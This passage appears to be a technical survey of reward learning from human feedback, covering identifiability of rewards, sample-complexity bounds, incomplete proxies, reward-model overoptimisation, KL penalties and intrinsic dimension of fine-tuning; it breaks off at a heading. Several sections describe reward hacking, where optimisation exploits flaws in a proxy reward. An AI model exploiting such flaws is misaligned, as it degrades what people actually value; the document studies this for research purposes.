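P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. An answer with 1 point more wins 73% of the time, and one with 3 points more wins 95% of the time. Only the difference matters. Rewards of 2 and 1 give the same probability as rewards of 102 and 101, so no number of comparisons can reveal a constant that someone adds to every reward. If raters only ever compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt.

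*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) describes an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for each step means the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. If raters compare stretches of behaviour of equal length, both reward functions predict exactly the same judgements. This ambiguity is harmless for a chatbot that only chooses among answers to one prompt, but it can be disastrous when the system also decides how long a task goes on. In the paper's grid-world experiments where episodes could end early, the standard method of learning rewards from preferences performed catastrophically without a workaround, with both simulated and human preferences.

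Raters who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about a reward function than raters who never do. In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should decline. Raters who never err rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their judgements cannot show whether the agent should gamble. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model would sometimes prefer safety to winning, about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. One could therefore infer the prize from the error rate, but only by repeating the same comparison many thousands of times and assuming that the model holds for such rare errors.

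### What infinite data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what many sources of feedback leave undetermined about the reward function. They consider tasks with a finite number of states, where the reward at each step may depend on the state, the action and the outcome. A run's total reward is the sum of its step rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ below 1. Their results assume infinite data from raters or experts who behave exactly as modelled.

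| Feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of stretches of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of complete runs, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for steps that no run can reach, and shifts of credit between steps |
| Comparisons of complete runs, without errors | All of that, the scale of the rewards, and possibly more |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes random errors | Rewards for unreachable steps, shifts of credit, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
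| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best wherever the expert goes |

The first row does not suffer from the added constant because the stretches differ in length, so the constant no longer cancels.

A shift of credit moves reward from one step to another without changing the discounted total. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a writer drafts a text and then finishes it. Adding 9 to the reward for drafting and subtracting 10 from the reward for finishing changes the total by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. In general, a shift gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a complete run, all the discounted terms cancel except the one for the starting state, so these shifts never change which policy is best in any environment.

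Some ambiguity is therefore harmless. By Skalse and colleagues' test, feedback suffices for a purpose exactly when any two reward functions that would produce the same feedback also give the same result for that purpose. Nearly all the feedback sources they study pass this test when the purpose is to compute the best policy in the environment where the feedback was collected. Error-free comparisons are an exception, for the reason the gamble illustrates.

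Many sources of feedback no longer identify the reward function once the environment changes. Suppose that an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability and that demonstrations have shown it to be worth 1 on average. Rewards of 1 for both outcomes fit the demonstrations, but so do 101 for A and −99 for B. If A's probability rises to 60% in deployment, the action is still worth 1 under the first pair of rewards but 21 under the second. Other pairs that fit the demonstrations could give it any other value. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem affects all feedback that, like demonstrations, depends only on the long-run value of each action. Wherever the outcome probabilities change at all, such feedback no longer restricts what the learned reward function assigns to the action. The result applies only if rewards can depend on outcomes, and comparisons that show raters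 the individual outcomes avoid it. But no source of feedback helps with states that were out of reach during training. Skalse and colleagues note that if a system mostly encounters such states, the learned reward depends mainly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

### Goals and mistakes

The table assumes that we know how people's goals lead to their choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is the process, biases included, that turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour π = p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. So even an observer who could predict a person's every action could not rule out any reward function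 from behaviour alone.

The Bradley-Terry model has a version of the same problem. Researchers often multiply the difference in rewards by a number β that measures how reliable the rater is. A rater with rewards r and β = 1 makes the same judgements as one with rewards −r and β = −1, who tends to choose whatever she values less. Developers exclude the second rater by assuming that β is positive. That assumption is sensible, but the comparisons provide no evidence for it.

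Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify the reward function, so we cannot dismiss perverse raters as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Every explanation (p, R) yields the behaviour once we apply p to R, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations come close to this minimum, such as that a person has no goals and simply acts this way, or that she wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does. A sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer. Reversing both the planner and the goals adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the exact opposite of her real goals is about as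 simple as the real ones.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol. The result therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily. Still, it is hard to see why an ordinary language would favour the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning someone's preferences requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A language model can also learn from what people write about mistakes, but writing is behaviour too, and using it as evidence requires assuming that people mean what they write.

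When training language models, developers can predict which answer raters will prefer without separating the raters' goals from their errors. They do need to separate the two if they want the answers raters would choose without those errors. For example, raters who favour longer answers may value length, or they may mistake it for quality. More comparisons of the same kind would confirm that they favour longer answers, but wouldn't show why.

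### When comparisons identify the best policy

With suitable assumptions about raters, identification is possible. The standard model assumes that raters add up the rewards within each stretch of behaviour they see. Knox and colleagues propose that raters instead judge how far each stretch departs from the best possible behaviour. The regret of taking action a in state s is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the highest total reward attainable from s, on average, and Q*(s, a) is the highest attainable after taking a. Suppose that one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall that it hasn't hit yet, while another shows a car escaping a likely crash with a scrape. The scrape costs points, so adding up rewards favours the first clip. Regret favours the second, as most people probably would.

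Knox and colleagues assume that raters are more likely to prefer the stretch with less regret, and that raters see every pair of stretches of a given length infinitely often. They prove that any reward function that best fits these judgements then has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stretch has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the top-ranked stretches are exactly the optimal ones. These stretches show which actions are optimal in each state, which is enough to determine the optimal policies. The proof works even if the raters never err or the discount factor is unknown. In the gambling example, raters would judge the decision to gamble, not its outcome. If the prize is 11, they would prefer a lost gamble to the safe option.

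But raters can judge this way only if they already recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less plausible where raters lack expertise, so the theorem shifts part of the difficulty from the learner to the rater. They also had people compare stretches of play in a delivery game. The regret model predicted these judgements better than the standard model did, and it led to policies that served the raters' interests better. This is good evidence for the regret model in tasks with many steps. For two complete answers to the same prompt, the models make the same predictions, because V* is the same for both answers and cancels.

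### How the error shrinks

Developers never have infinite data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward model that computes a weighted sum of d features, r = θ · φ, where the features φ typically come from a pretrained language model without its last layer. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and training picks the weights θ that make their judgements most probable. Call the difference in reward between the two answers of a pair the gap. With n comparisons and probability at least 1 − δ,

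√(average over compared pairs of (estimated gap − true gap)²) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant. For the 209,000 comparisons in the OLMo 3 experiment and 95% confidence, the square root on the right is 0.008 if there are 10 features and 0.14 if there are 4,000. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The number of parameters in the language model doesn't appear, although this is partly because the analysis keeps the features fixed, whereas developers usually train them further.

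The left side averages over the pairs that raters compared, so it doesn't limit the error in any direction those pairs leave out. The reward model described earlier learned weights of 2.5 for accuracy and −0.5 for courtesy, where the intended weights were both 1. If the more accurate answer in every pair is also more courteous by the same amount, both sets of weights predict every judgement equally well, however many comparisons raters make. If raters then choose between an accurate, rude answer with features (1, −1) and an inaccurate, polite one with features (−1, 1), the intended weights predict an even split, but the learned weights score the rude answer 6 points higher and predict that 99.8% of raters would choose it.

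We can also calculate how far two equally accurate reward models can disagree in general. Zhu and colleagues assume that the weight vector has length at most B and the feature vector length at most L, so all rewards lie between −BL and BL. If the comparisons determine a part of the weight vector with length s, the remaining part can point either way along an unseen direction, and the two models can differ about a single answer by as much as

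2L √(B² − s²).

When s is 80% of B, this is 60% of the whole range of rewards. Even this limit comes from the assumption about B, not from the feedback.

More judgements about the same answers do little to fill such gaps. A ranking of four answers provides six comparisons, but their feature differences span at most three directions, because three of the differences are sums of the other three. The choice of answers to show therefore matters as much as the number of judgements developers collect.

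Zhu and colleagues also show that a policy can do badly even when the reward model's average error on the compared pairs is small. In some problems, always choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, however many comparisons there are. Answers that appear in few comparisons can be overestimated by chance, and choosing the highest estimate tends to select them. A pessimistic policy avoids this by lowering the estimates for answers that are poorly represented in the data. If the data cover good answers well enough, its expected loss shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ)) / n). But pessimism doesn't show whether people would have liked the unfamiliar answers it avoids.

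### Do complex values take billions of demonstrations?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* contains a much more pessimistic calculation, based on a theorem about learning from an expert's demonstrations in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). The theorem assumes that the true reward in each state is a weighted sum of k known features between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm estimates the expert's discounted total for each feature over a run, then looks for a policy with about the same totals. Total reward is the weighted sum of these totals, so such a policy does about as well as the expert whatever the weights are, and the algorithm need not identify the reward function.

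Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most ε if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, (ε(1 − γ))² is one millionth. For k = 10, the formula gives 20 million × log 400, or about 120 million demonstrations. For k = 1,000, it gives 2 billion × log 40,000, or about 21 billion. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* concludes from such figures that people's values are learnable only if they are low-dimensional, since nobody could collect 20 billion demonstrations.

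The theorem does not support this conclusion, because it gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not a necessary one. With a better proof or algorithm, far fewer might be enough. The essay also treats ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but with γ = 0.99, total reward can reach 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. A tolerance of 10% means ε = 10, which divides both figures by 10,000.

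A loose step in the proof also accounts for most of the effect of k. Abbeel and Ng estimate each feature's total to within ε/(2√k), so that the combined error over all features, measured as a Euclidean distance, is at most ε/2. But the absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the error in total reward can never exceed the largest error in any single feature. It is enough to estimate each total to within ε/2 and then find a policy that matches every estimate equally closely. By the same reasoning as in the original proof, this takes

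m ≥ 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, and the number of features now matters only through the logarithm.

| Demonstrations that suffice (γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05) | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Published bound, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Published bound, ε = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Tighter bound, ε = 0.1 | 12 million | 21 million |
| Tighter bound, ε = 10 | 1,200 | 2,100 |

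Having 100 times as many features thus calls for less than twice as many demonstrations. Even these numbers are only sufficient.

Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed very few demonstrations. In a grid world with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the published formula requires a billion demonstrations at ε = 0.1, but a handful brought the learned policy close to the expert's performance. The algorithm needed even fewer when it was given the list of features that carried reward, so a lower dimension helps somewhat. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough to reproduce each of five driving styles, including one that hits as many cars as possible.

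The assumptions are a more serious limitation than the number of demonstrations. The learner must know the relevant features and act in the same environment as the expert. If the true reward contains something that the features can't express, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the missing part. Abbeel and Ng chose 15 features by hand for the driving simulator, such as the lane and the distance to the nearest car, but nobody has such a list for everything people want from a language model.

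### How many judgements are necessary?

Counting gives a simple lower bound on how many comparisons any method needs to identify a reward function. The answers to n yes-or-no questions can come out in at most 2^n ways. If each of d weights can take ten values, there are 10^d possible reward functions, so telling them all apart takes at least d × log₂ 10 comparisons. This is about 33 for 10 features and 3,300 for 1,000. Zhu and colleagues' upper bound also grows roughly in proportion to d. Identifying the weights, unlike matching an expert's performance, therefore gets harder with each added dimension, but a thousand dimensions are not obviously out of reach for a developer with 209,000 comparisons. A model that starts with a good guess at the weights can need fewer comparisons on average.

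Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proves a lower bound in a more general setting. N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. For each objective, they must come to expect nearly the same value, differing by at most ε with a probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi states that in the worst case this takes on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so the difficulty comes only from what they don't know.

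The proof uses objectives that Nayebi designed to be hard. Each agent privately holds a random number, and the objective's value is the sum of these numbers, suitably scaled. The numbers for one objective carry no information about those for another, so the agents must communicate afresh for each objective. For a pair of agents, each objective takes at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.25 bits, so one person and one AI system would need at least about 2,250 bits for 1,000 objectives. They would need at least as many yes-or-no comparisons, since each conveys at most one bit. The bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of unrelated objectives is enormous.

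Human values may not have this structure. M counts separate objectives, not features of a reward. If a million objectives were weighted sums of the same ten features with the same ten weights, learning those weights would settle all of them. The factor N² is also doubtful. Nayebi adds up the bits for every pair of agents as though each pair had to communicate separately. The agents could instead pass a running total from one to the next and then send the final sum back round. This takes about 2N messages of roughly log₂(N²/ε) bits each. For 100 agents and ε = 0.1, the total is about 3,300 bits, compared with 11,000 from adding up the pairs.

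Nayebi also gives an upper bound, which grows in proportion to the number of possible states of a task, and that number can be exponential in the length of the input. But this part of the bound covers the messages that agents may need to reach a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence. Nayebi cites a result by Scott Aaronson that two agents who already have a common prior need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, or 2,000 for the values above, regardless of the number of states. Whether a model and its raters start with a common prior can therefore matter more than the number of states.

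### How many dimensions do preferences have?

The formulas leave d and k open, and researchers have tried to measure them. One method is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, then the one at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* quotes *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, which splits preferences into 2,048 such directions. Among the first 100, most of the directions that performed well came before the 40th. This suggests that tens of directions, rather than thousands, carry most of what can be learned from such data. In another study, the four components that reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training accounted for only about 15% of the variance, so share of variance is a poor measure of importance.

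The essay also proposes a way to test whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, a model's predictions of a person's further judgements should improve quickly at first and level off after about 150 comparisons. Such a result would be evidence about the kinds of questions in the test, but it would not show that the same ten dimensions cover other kinds.

Variance in preference data depends on which answers raters see as well as on what they value. Principal component analysis of the differences between compared answers finds the directions that the comparisons cover best, which are also where Zhu and colleagues' bound is tightest. Suppose that one pair in 10,000 differs in whether an answer helps a poisoner, and that every pair differs by the same amount in clarity. The variance for poisoning is then a ten-thousandth of that for clarity, so the analysis would rank poisoning near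 the bottom even if people cared about it most. The bound on the error in its weight would be 100 times as large as the bound for clarity. With 4,000 features and 209,000 comparisons, the bounds before multiplying by C are 0.14 for clarity and 14 for poisoning, and an error of 14 points is enough to reverse a near-certain preference.

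## What happens when a learned reward leaves out things people care about?

A reward model that rarely sees comparisons about poisoning may end up ignoring it. This makes no difference to most answers, which have nothing to do with poison. But when a language model is trained to produce the highest-scoring answers, an answer may gain points by getting worse in a way the reward model ignores. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when optimising such an incomplete reward is bound to do harm.

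### Four attributes and one budget

Their model describes the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. People's utility U and a cost C both rise with every attribute. Only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so once C reaches 0, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. An AI system receives a proxy utility that rises with J of the attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the rest. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

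Theorem 1 states that if the world settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one of them were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy further, so the world would not yet have settled.

Leaving things people care about out of a reward doesn't by itself make people worse off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy reward includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. The figures below are not in the paper, but they follow from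 its formulas if each value has a minimum of zero and the platform starts with high diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The balanced state (5, 5, 5, 5) is the best possible, with a utility of 20. Until the platform reaches it, optimising only half of what the designers care about still raises utility. Full optimisation raises revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each but lowers utility to 14.1, which is less than at the start. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 1% and lowers utility by 12%.

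Theorem 2 concerns unlimited losses of utility. It requires that, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach that level form a compact set, which here means that they don't stretch infinitely far in any direction. Moving the world far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this result isn't guaranteed for some incomplete proxies.

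Two small examples show what the condition rules out. Suppose people value x + y, the possible states are those with eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and the world starts at the best of them, (0, 0). A system that maximises x alone can raise x to 0.49 by lowering y to −1. Lowering y to −10 raises x only to 0.69 and leaves utility at −9.3, but the system continues because x is still rising slightly. If the constraint is instead x + y ≤ 0, lowering y by one unit always allows x to rise by one unit, so utility stays at 0. The states with a utility of at least −1 then form an endless strip, so they aren't compact. Utility can therefore fall without limit only if the trade-offs get worse as the system goes on, as they do for most things people value.

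Theorem 2 does not cover the recommendation platform, although the paper presents the platform as an instance. A well-being of −3 uses as much of the budget as +3, so pushing well-being below zero frees no budget, and full optimisation ends at 14.1 however low the minimum is.

### Which assumptions matter?

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on every attribute drawing on the same resources. If diversity and well-being drew on separate resources, the system would gain nothing by lowering them. Answers from a language model only partly meet this condition. A short answer has little room for both details and caveats, so these compete, but it can be both accurate and polite with almost no extra words.

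A proxy can also do harm if it includes every attribute but weights them wrongly. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) discusses simple measures that stand in for complex values, such as test scores for education. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore some attributes entirely. If the platform's proxy weighted revenue ten times as much as each of the other three attributes, full optimisation would give a utility of 12.8, worse than if the proxy left out diversity and well-being altogether. If it overweighted revenue by only 10%, utility would be 19.98.

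Even a small error in a learned reward can keep an agent from pursuing the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal. Going on to the real goal brings a much larger reward, but the agent must then spend a long time in a state that gives little. It therefore gets the highest average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate goal.

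Cross and colleagues prove a general result for worlds in which the attributes are bounded. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. A proxy that values every attribute can lead to a utility of η or less if and only if some efficient state has a utility that low. For the platform, the worst efficient states put everything into one attribute, as in (10, 0, 0, 0), so such a proxy could lead to half the best attainable utility. The theorem shows only that bad proxies exist. How often training produces one depends on the training process's inductive bias, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge.

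### Changing the proxy along the way

The proxy is also fixed in this model, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own remedy is to let it change. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it, or (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). On the platform this is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. By Theorem 3, if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and the system wastes no resources, small enough gains in the proxy are also gains in utility. People can then inspect the result and choose a new proxy before the system goes too far. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement are the right proxy until the system reaches (5, 5, 5, 5).

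If the system can also keep all the omitted attributes constant, people can reach the best state by repeatedly giving it a proxy that pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one. Starting again from (1, 1, 7, 7), optimising revenue and diversity leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. Optimising engagement and well-being next leads to (5, 5, 5, 5), even though each proxy covers only two of the four attributes.

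The remedy is demanding because people must know which attributes currently matter most, including those they found too hard to measure. The system must also change the world slowly relative to the pace of the updates, and must not obstruct them. If the system might waste resources, so that a tiny gain in revenue could greatly reduce well-being, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

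### Do learned reward models behave this way?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton looked for the same rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against the proxies. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the distance from the starting model by KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

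The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gains in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict those for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons generally helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

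In the best-of-n formula, the benefit αd grows in proportion to d, but the loss βd² grows with its square, so the same flaw can be harmless in one use and do serious damage in another. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the loss cancels half of the benefit. At a tenth of the peak distance, the loss cancels only 5% of the benefit, so a developer would hardly notice it. At twice the peak distance, it cancels all of the benefit, and beyond that the answers are worse than unoptimised ones.

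Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise were normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would add half a point of gold score on average, however strong the optimisation. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers that have become unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer answers were always better in those comparisons, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. They liken this to the omissions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The curves are similar, but the experiment doesn't show that a shared budget causes the fall.

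Methods that train no separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

Here too, developers can update the proxy by collecting fresh comparisons of the current model's answers and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds would add βd log k to the gain from reinforcement learning. At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, four rounds would yield 2.4 times that gain. This extrapolation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

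### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves a gain of this order. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The recommended K grows like log(pM), from 6.4 to 12.6 nats. So 500 times as much feedback justifies moving only about twice as far from the starting model.

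The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing some answers gives no information about the others. Real reward models do generalise to those other answers, but the rule still fitted well in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while growth in proportion to M explained 57%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

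Better reward models can delay the point at which further optimisation lowers gold scores. *APLOT* (2025) presents a training method for reward models and reports that gold scores rose over the whole range of its best-of-n test. But best-of-n doesn't move a model very far from where it started, so gold scores may still peak and then fall under stronger optimisation.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) replaces the gold model with human ratings, from data sets in which several people judged the same summaries, translations or stories. The researchers model the gain as Ad + Bd², the same form as the best-of-n formula. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the rest, with smaller errors than using A alone. In a small test with actual preference training, scored by a reward model, the gain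 was about half of what idealised optimisation would give at the same distance. They make no claim about strong optimisation. Their forecasts stop at a KL divergence of 0.1, which is less than the 0.19 produced by choosing the better of two answers.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers often limit overoptimisation by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

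average proxy reward − c × KL divergence from the starting model.

The best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/c), where c is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one answer's reward is 3 points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 20 when c = 1 and about 10 trillion when c = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore keeps the model close to the answers it was already likely to give, which are also the ones the comparisons are most likely to cover.

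The penalty limits how far a flawed proxy can pull the model off course, but it doesn't improve the proxy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at a given distance was the same with and without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can also fail outright when the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose an error gives one in a billion of the starting model's answers a proxy reward of a million. A model that gives such answers once in 100,000 times raises its average reward by 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.0001 nats. Almost all its answers are as good or bad as before. If errors became exponentially rarer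 with size, so that the starting model gave such an answer with probability e^(−1,000,000), the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit, provided that the errors are independent of true utility and that utility itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound. They think real errors probably aren't independent of true utility. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring inputs to the larger one found a text with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. However, the language model was so unlikely to produce this text that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

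Some developers no longer use the penalty, which removes one safeguard against a flawed reward. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), recent large-scale training runs have succeeded without an explicit penalty, and one team argued that a model should be free to move far from its starting point if this improves its reasoning.

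In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy that scores highest on a fixed reward for outcomes. Under their conditions, nearly every such reward leads to catastrophe unless it contains an impractically large number of bits about what people want. Under these conditions, random behaviour is safe, and the right amount of optimisation produces valuable results. They note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward, have been benign, and that designers could usually fix the reward afterwards.

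## How few parameters does fine-tuning need, and what follows from that?

Fine-tuning only has to specify a change to a pretrained model, not describe what people want from scratch. Researchers have measured how small this change can be by letting training adjust only a few numbers. In one case, adjusting 13 numbers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on mathematical word problems from 76% to 91%. Such results are the main evidence for the reply that training moves a model along few dimensions.

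### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the method. They freeze the starting weights θ₀, a list of D numbers, and train a much shorter list v of d numbers. A fixed random table P with D rows and d columns spreads v over all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + Pv.

Training begins with v at zero, so the model starts at θ₀. Every weight can then change, but the weights together can move in only d independent directions. The researchers repeat the training with larger values of d until the model reaches 90% of the score of a fully trained one. They chose this threshold because requiring the full score gave erratic results, and sometimes took nearly as many dimensions as the model has parameters.

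The smallest d that works is an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, which Li and colleagues define as

intrinsic dimension = D − s,

where s is the dimension of the set of solutions. In their example, a model has 1,000 weights, of which the first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. These are ten constraints, so from any solution there are 990 directions in which the weights can move and still solve the problem. The intrinsic dimension is 10, and training in random subspaces first succeeds at d = 10.

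| Task and type of network | Parameters | Needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| The video game Pong, convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Handwritten digits with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
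| Large photographs (ImageNet), convolutional | 1,248,424 | More than 500,000 |

The numbers are often small, but ImageNet required over 40% of the parameters. Li and colleagues also trained 20 fully connected networks of different sizes on the handwritten digits. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the measured dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. They concluded that each extra parameter mostly adds one more dimension to the set of solutions.

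The random labels show that the number of dimensions is a meaningful measure. A network can learn such labels only by memorising them, and this took about 250 times as many dimensions as learning the true ones. But the number of dimensions is a poor estimate of the number of bits. Fifty thousand labels with ten possible values contain about 166,000 bits, whereas the 190,000 numbers used to memorise them take up about 6 million bits at 32 bits each.

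Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, and also let training set the size of the change separately for each layer. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed 207 trainable parameters to judge whether two sentences mean the same, and 774 for a similar task with pairs of questions. BERT-Base, which is smaller and older, needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. As the researchers pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch, the number needed for fine-tuning tasks kept falling, although pretraining did not use those tasks' data. Larger models also tended to need fewer trainable parameters.

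The 90% threshold makes these figures look slightly more impressive than they are. If full training gets 85% of the answers right, meeting the threshold takes only 76.5%. On a yes-or-no task, where guessing gets 50%, that is about three quarters of the improvement full training makes over guessing.

### Low-rank adapters

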